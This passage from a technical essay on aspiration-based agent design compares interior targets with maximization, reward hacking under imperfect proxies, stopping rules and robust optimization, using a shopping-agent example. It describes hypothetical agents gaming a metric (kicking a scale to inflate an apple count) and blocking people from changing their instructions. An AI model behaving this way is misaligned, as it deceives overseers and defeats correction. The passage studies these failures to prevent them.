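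Heitzig's design avoids this theorem for another reason. Its safety criteria can make the agent more likely to choose one of two plans with the same expected utility, so the choice no longer depends on expected utilities alone. The more general theorem may still apply if the criteria have so little weight that a change of request can redirect the agent to outcomes that require power. The reply therefore works only if the criteria measure the power or damage in question.

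The disordering potential reflects some kinds of power, such as the extra futures that the storeroom key made possible, but it doesn't reflect the noise. After either a quiet or a loud first day, the shopper has six possible actions on each of the two remaining days, which makes 36 possible futures, so both forms get the same score. The variance of apples and pears is also the same for both.

The criterion can even reward an agent for destroying other people's options along with its own, because it penalizes having many possible futures. Suppose a loud first morning drives the pear seller away for the rest of the errand. The shopper can buy its pear that morning and still fulfil the request for (1, 1), but afterwards it has only four possible actions a day, and so 16 possible futures instead of 36. Since the planner favours a low disordering potential, with β = 1 it is 2.25 times as likely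 to buy the pear loudly as quietly.

Deviation from a default policy is more promising, because people's habits reflect many concerns that nobody has written down. If the household is loud on 5% of days, a shopper that reproduces its behaviour does only 0.15 units of damage on average. The planner needs a good model of the household, but no information about whether noise is harmful.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine a stricter rule. If the robot keeps every attribute outside its objective constant, then any improvement in the objective, suitably defined, makes people better off. They note that the rule is hard to apply to a large and unknown set of attributes. A shopper could keep the noise constant only if its designer had recorded the noise somewhere.

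They also let people change the robot's objective at regular intervals. If the robot doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough, people can keep choosing objectives that make them better off, until the attributes they care about most all matter equally. In the shopper's case, the household would hear the noise on the first day and add it to the metrics that evening, so the damage would be one unit instead of three. Such corrections come too late for damage that is already serious on the first day. They also work only if the robot doesn't stop people from changing its instructions, so the shopper would have to leave its phone connected.

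## When giving up the best achievable return is worth it

A household that likes both apples and pears could object to the target (1, 1), because the shopper could bring home two apples and one pear in the same three days. One outcome Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one. If more of each metric is better, (2, 1) dominates (1, 1), and so does every other point on the long side from (1, 2) to (2, 1).

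The objection applies to every interior target, because the agent can always improve every metric a little at once, including metrics where less is better, such as money spent.

One can put a minimum price on depth. Let w contain the household's values for the metrics, and let M be the highest weighted sum that any policy can achieve. A target e of depth δ is a mixture of the centre c, with weight δ, and a boundary point that is worth at most M. Therefore

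M − w·e ≥ δ · (M − w·c).

The household gives up at least the fraction δ of the difference between the best achievable value and the value at the centre. If it values both fruits equally, the best value is 3 and the centre is worth 2, so with the target (1.4, 1.4), which has a depth of δ = 0.2, it gives up 0.2 pieces of fruit per episode. For a weekly errand, that is about ten pieces a year, compared with 52 for the target (1, 1).

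An agent can also reach a boundary target without an open-ended search. In *[Aspiration-based designs] 1. Informal introduction*, an agent counts as a maximizer only if its decision algorithm takes an objective function and runs an optimization algorithm on it. Without this condition, every agent would be a maximizer, because any behaviour maximizes some function. A household that knows the shop and asks for three apples has chosen a corner of the triangle, but it knows what fulfilling the request looks like. Boundary targets are more worrying when nobody knows in advance how the agent will reach them.

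### Improving on a target that is too easy

Goal programming is an older planning method from operations research. A planner sets a numerical goal for each objective, and a computer looks for the solution closest to these goals. Researchers in this field treat a solution inside the feasible region, rather than on its boundary, as a defect. *The Efficacy of Utility Functions for Multicriteria Hospital Case-Mix Planning* (2023) describes the problem for hospitals that set goals for the number of patients in each group. Even if the hospital could treat more patients in every group, goal programming returns the original goals, since no other solution is closer to them.

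A dominated solution is usually repaired in a second step. *A Multicriteria Macroeconomic Model with Intertemporal Equity and Spatial Spillovers* (2019) tests whether the solution is Pareto-efficient, meaning that no other solution dominates it, and moves to an efficient one if it isn't. *An Efficient Application of Goal Programming to Tackle Multiobjective Problems* (2025) mentions methods that continue the search from the first solution to find others that dominate it.

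Wierzbicki (1998), in *Reference Point Methods in Vector Optimization and Decision Support*, traces the defect to minimizing the distance to a goal. That distance shrinks as the outcome approaches the goal but grows again once the outcome exceeds it, so minimizing it penalizes a surplus. Setting only goals that are out of reach would avoid this, but planners could then no longer ask for what they want.

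His reference-point method keeps the goal and replaces closeness with "coming close or better". If the goal is out of reach, the program looks for an efficient outcome that misses it by similar amounts in each objective. If the goal is attainable without any surplus, the program returns it unchanged. If there is a surplus, the program improves on all the objectives. A common way to do this is to maximize

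s(q) = minᵢ (qᵢ − rᵢ) + ε · Σᵢ (qᵢ − rᵢ),

where r is the reference point, q is the outcome and ε is a small positive number. For the shopper, this gives the following results.

| Reference point | Result |
|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1.5, 1.5) |
| (1.4, 0.8) | (1.8, 1.2) |
| (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| (3, 1) | (2.5, 0.5) |

The ε term matters when one objective can't improve. If the shop had only one pear, the first term would give (1, 1) and (2, 1) the same score, because neither exceeds the goal for pears. The ε term would break the tie in favour of the extra apple. De Castro (2025), in *On Bivariate Achievement Scalarizing Functions*, notes that one can also adjust distance measures so that they give efficient points whether or not the reference point is achievable.

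An agent that uses this method always ends up on the boundary, so it turns a moderate request into maximization. Whether that is acceptable depends on an assumption in Wierzbicki's original account, *A Mathematical Basis for Satisficing Decision Making* (1980). He imagines a boss who sets aspiration levels and a staff who work out the plans. If the levels can be exceeded, the staff may distribute the surplus according to their own preferences. But he assumes that boss and staff share the same complete list of objectives and agree on what it means to improve each one. He suggests treating the budget and the available time as objectives too, so that the staff don't use them up unnecessarily.

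A surplus does no harm if the list includes everything people care about, but if the list is incomplete, the staff may lose something that isn't on it. Suppose the shopper can get a third piece of fruit only by knocking on the shopkeeper's door at night, and nobody has listed the shopkeeper's sleep. The reference-point method will send the shopper to the door, while a shopper with the target (1, 1) at least doesn't need to go.

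### Failing on purpose

The loss from an interior target is easiest to see when the metric is the probability of success. Suppose an agent has to deliver parcels with a success probability between 0.95 and 0.97, but could achieve 0.999. If it uses its best method, it has to abandon between 2.9% and 4.9% of the deliveries to stay within the range. It could instead switch to a less reliable method, but in either case the additional failures don't benefit the customer.

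Such a cap is meant to avoid the extreme measures that the last few percentage points may require, but it doesn't rule them out. With a cap of 0.97, a shopper that can guarantee getting its apple by reserving the shop's entire stock can still reserve it all in 97% of episodes and stay at home in the other 3%.

A better design sets only a lower limit on success, say 0.95, and adds a metric that counts reservations, with a strict upper limit. The shopper may then succeed as often as ordinary shopping allows. This aspiration set reaches the boundary only where success is high and reservations are few, and there the boundary is harmless. However, this design requires the designer to have thought of reservations. A cap on success doesn't require that foresight, but it provides no protection in this example.

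### When a higher measurement is not an improvement

The argument from dominance assumes that higher or lower is always better for each metric, which isn't true of many requests. Dima and colleagues note that several metrics can together describe a single objective, such as making a cup of tea. The drinker wants a certain amount of water at a certain temperature, not as much water and heat as possible. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) treats a similar problem from biology, in which an animal eats to bring its internal state closer to a set point. When value falls with distance from a set point, nothing dominates a target at that point, even in the middle of the feasible region.

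Even where more is better, the metric may only be a measurable proxy for what people care about. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* examines when maximizing a proxy does harm. It uses Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, in which a maximizer drives all ignored attributes to their minimum. In one example, people care equally about happiness x and beauty y but can measure only happiness. Neither can be negative, and limited resources require that 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20.

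The best state has x = y ≈ 3.32, with a total value of 6.64. An agent that maximizes happiness ends up with x ≈ 4.25 and no beauty, so the total is 4.25. This is 1.75 less than the total if the world started at (3, 3) and 0.25 more if it started at (2, 2), but still far below the best state.

Neth therefore asks separately whether maximizing the proxy falls short of the best state and whether it is worse than doing nothing. It falls short whenever the best state contains more than the minimum of some ignored attribute. It is worse than doing nothing if some ignored attribute is now above its minimum and every state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one. This second condition seems likely to hold for a well-functioning household but less so for one in serious trouble, so the case for moderation is stronger when the present state is better.

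Neth also considers "chill optimization", in which people pursue the proxy until things get worse, then stop and look for a better one. They would have to notice the decline, which is difficult if the harm is delayed or has other possible causes.

### Pursuing an imperfect reward harder and harder

In 2023, Karwowski and colleagues measured how often this kind of reversal occurs in small artificial environments, including grids, trees and random transition tables. For each environment, they drew two reward functions at random and treated one as the true reward. They mixed the two in ten proportions to make proxies of varying quality, then computed soft maximizers of increasing strength for each proxy. The experiments comprised 30,400 data points, and in 19.3% of the experiments the true reward first rose and then fell as the maximizers grew stronger.

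In the other four fifths, stronger optimization never lowered the true reward below an earlier peak. These rewards were random, so neither figure can be used to predict how often a carefully designed reward would fail. But the experiments show that reversal is common, though it doesn't happen in most cases.

Their explanation uses the polytope of occupancy measures, where every reward function is linear and so has a direction of steepest increase. They measure a proxy's quality by the angle between its direction and that of the true reward, ignoring components that no policy can affect. If the designer values an apple at 2 and a pear at 1, but the household values an apple at 1 and a pear at 2, the angle between the two rewards is 60 degrees.

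A shopper that starts with uniformly random choices and follows the steepest ascent of the designer's reward first replaces idle days with apples, which moves its expected Total from (1, 1) to (2, 1). With no idle days left, it can increase the reward only by replacing pears with apples, which moves the Total to (3, 0). The Total's value to the household rises from 3 to 4, then falls back to 3.

The reversal happens on the boundary, and this is true in general. Inside the polytope, the agent can move straight in the proxy's direction, which raises the true reward if the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees. At the boundary the path has to bend, and the true reward may fall in the new direction. After its first segment, the path of steepest ascent runs entirely along the boundary.

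An imperfect proxy is not in itself a reason to choose a target inside the boundary. If a designer is sure that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, no policy in the interior of the polytope is the best choice, because a small step in the proxy's direction would improve every true reward that the designer considers possible.

It is a reason to stop before the end of the path. Karwowski and colleagues prove a theorem about when to do so. Let J be the expected proxy return, η the occupancy measure, ‖R‖ the length of the proxy's vector after removing what no policy can affect, and θ the largest angle that the designer considers possible. Some true reward within this angle gives policy A a higher return than policy B if and only if

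(J(B) − J(A)) / ‖η_B − η_A‖ < sin θ · ‖R‖.

The left side is the proxy gain per unit of distance. An agent should stop as soon as the next step gains too little for the distance it covers. On a path where this ratio keeps falling, as it does for steepest ascent, the rule finds the policy with the best worst case. For the shopper, the ratio is ‖R‖ on the way to (2, 1) and half that afterwards. Since sin 30° = 1/2, a designer who allows for an error of up to 30 degrees in the reward can let the shopper continue to (3, 0), but one who allows for up to 60 degrees should stop it at (2, 1).

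Stopping early can still leave a policy on the boundary, because the point (2, 1) is on the long side of the triangle. The soft maximizers in the experiments, like the earlier Boltzmann-rational shopper, stay inside the region at any finite strength and move towards the corner as they approach that side. The table compares the policies, with depth measured from (1, 1).

| Policy | Expected Total | Depth | Designer's value | Household's value |
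|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random | (1, 1) | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Best soft maximizer for the household | (2.00, 0.73) | 0.27 | 4.73 | 3.46 |
| Steepest ascent, stopped early | (2, 1) | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Full maximizer | (3, 0) | 0 | 6 | 3 |

If the designer can adjust only the strength of a soft maximizer, the best setting leads to an interior point. If any policy were available, the household would do better on the boundary, though not at the corner where the designer's reward is highest.

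In their tests, Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule prevented every reversal, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment. The rule stops as soon as any possible true reward would fall, even if most of the others would still rise. If the shopper's designer had been right about the fruit, stopping at (2, 1) would have lost the household a sixth of the achievable value. Losses in the tests tended to be smaller when the angle was small, but if the designer underestimates the angle, the rule may provide no protection.

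### Staying close to known behaviour

More recent methods measure a proxy's quality by how well it works under familiar conditions. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) builds on a definition of reward hacking from Laidlaw and colleagues (2025). A proxy is r-correlated with the true reward if their correlation is r > 0 in the situations a reference policy encounters. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

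Laidlaw and colleagues' method, ORPO, maximizes

J(π) − σ · √(1−r²) · √χ²,

where J(π) is the expected proxy reward and σ is the proxy's standard deviation under the reference policy. To compute χ², one divides the agent's occupancy measure by that of the reference policy, subtracts 1, squares the result and averages it under the reference policy. It is thus another way of using the density ratio that limited the damage from quantilizers.

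Liu and colleagues instead look for the policy with the best return under the least favourable reward that has the required correlation. If both rewards are scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, and m is the agent's average proxy reward, they prove that

true gain over the reference policy ≥ r·m − √(1−r²) · √(χ² − m²).

This bound applies to policies that take only actions the reference policy also takes with some probability.

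Suppose the shopper's reference policy is to choose uniformly at random. The designer's and the household's rewards then have a correlation of 0.5. In ordinary units, the bound guarantees a gain of 1 over three days at (2, 1) and a gain of 0 at (3, 0), equal to the gains in the table. The method would choose (2, 1), as the stopping rule does. ORPO would go slightly further, to about (2.1, 0.9), which is worth 3.9 to the household.

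Neither method favours the interior, because the gain and the penalty both grow in proportion to the distance along any fixed direction from the reference policy. If a short step is worth taking, a longer one in the same direction is better, so an exact solution lies on the boundary of the occupancy polytope. The penalty affects which part of the boundary the agent reaches. To make the agent stop inside, a designer would need either an explicit target or a penalty that grows faster than the gain, such as χ² without the square root.

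Liu and colleagues tested their method in five environments, including traffic control, pandemic policy and the training of a language model. In the traffic task, the proxy rewarded speed, while the true reward was based on commuting time. Their policies had better worst-case returns than ORPO's, as expected from a method that optimizes the worst case, and remained competitive on the true reward. In a broader test, they evaluated the traffic and pandemic policies on 1,000 randomly drawn rewards for each of several correlations. Their policies usually had higher average returns and less variation.

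A designer still has to choose r without knowing the true reward. The values that worked best in training ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose monitoring. Correlation also provides no information about situations the reference policy never encounters, where the true reward may be arbitrarily bad. Liu and colleagues excluded episodes with such situations from the returns and reported their frequency separately. Estimating the density ratio more carefully made such episodes much rarer in some environments.

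Rare, very large errors in the metric are a problem for moderate targets too. Suppose a scale counts the shopper's apples, and a kick makes it register 1,000. A shopper with a target of one apple could kick the scale in one episode out of a thousand and otherwise do nothing. The expected count would be exactly 1, but the household would never get an apple. A maximizer would kick the scale every time, which somebody would probably notice. The designer can remove most of the incentive to kick the scale by capping the count at one apple a day, the most the shopper can really buy.

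### When returns diminish

All these results assume that the true reward is linear in the occupancy measure. The third apple is then worth as much as the first, so there is always some boundary policy that nothing beats. Heitzig's group studied a shopping problem in which the value of each good diminishes. A household divides a budget among several goods, and its utility is

Σ cⱼ · log fⱼ,

where fⱼ is the share of the budget spent on good j and cⱼ is how much the household values that good. The best choice is to spend in proportion to the values. If the agent leaves out a good that the household cares about, utility falls to minus infinity, so the worst budgets lie on the boundary and the best are inside.

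The agent knows only estimates of the true values, each off by a random factor. The group drew many sets of true and estimated values, ranked 1,000 random budgets by the estimates, and computed the average true utility at each rank. When the logarithm of the error had a standard deviation of 1, so that a typical estimate was too high or too low by a factor of about 2.7, average true utility kept rising from about −50 at rank 200 to about −37 for the budget with the highest estimate.

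With a standard deviation of 3 (a typical factor of 20), true utility rose until about rank 950, then dropped sharply in the top 50. The budget at the 95th percentile was better than the one at the top. The effect was stronger with few goods and when the household valued the goods more equally.

Large errors in the agent's value estimates push the estimated optimum towards the edge of the region, where mistakes reduce a diminishing-returns utility most. Suppose a household values two goods equally, but the agent overestimates the value of one by a factor of 20 and so spends 95% of the budget on it. If both true values are 1, the household's utility is −3.09, compared with −1.39 for an equal split. If the factor is only 2.7, the agent spends 73% on the overestimated good and utility is −1.63.

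A minimum depth does help here. Suppose the designer requires the agent to spend at least 10% of the budget on each good, which is a depth of 0.2 measured from the equal split. With the overestimate of 20, this raises utility from −3.09 to −2.41. If one good really is 20 times as valuable as the other, the requirement lowers utility, but the loss is only about a twentieth of the gain in the first case when each is divided by the sum of the household's values. The agent must buy the mixed basket rather than choose at random which good to spend the whole budget on, because such a lottery has a utility of minus infinity even with the same average shares.

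Better use of the estimates might make the requirement unnecessary. The group expects that an agent that correctly understood how errors arise would account for them and show no reversal. An agent that misjudged the size of the errors might still show one, which is when a designer would most want a margin.

In the group's second model, an agent infers a person's utility from a noisy ranking of 20 example states. Each state has five quantities between −1 and 1, and true utility is zero on the boundary, so that the best state is always inside. Among 1,000 test states, the one the agent rated highest was in the best tenth by true utility in about a quarter of 100 simulations, and in the worst fifth in another quarter. A random pick would land in the worst fifth 20% of the time. With only 100 simulations, the gap between a quarter and 20% could be chance, but the agent's top-rated state was clearly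 not a reliable choice.

Neither Karwowski and colleagues nor Heitzig's group tested where to place an aspiration set. They varied how strongly an agent pursued a flawed measure, or how highly a choice ranked on it. *Aspiration-based Q-Learning* gave agents target returns, but tested whether they could learn to reach them. A direct test would give the same agent the same flawed metrics with targets at several depths, and compare the true value of its behavior. It would need both linear and diminishing returns, since the best depth in the shopping examples is zero in one case and positive in the other.
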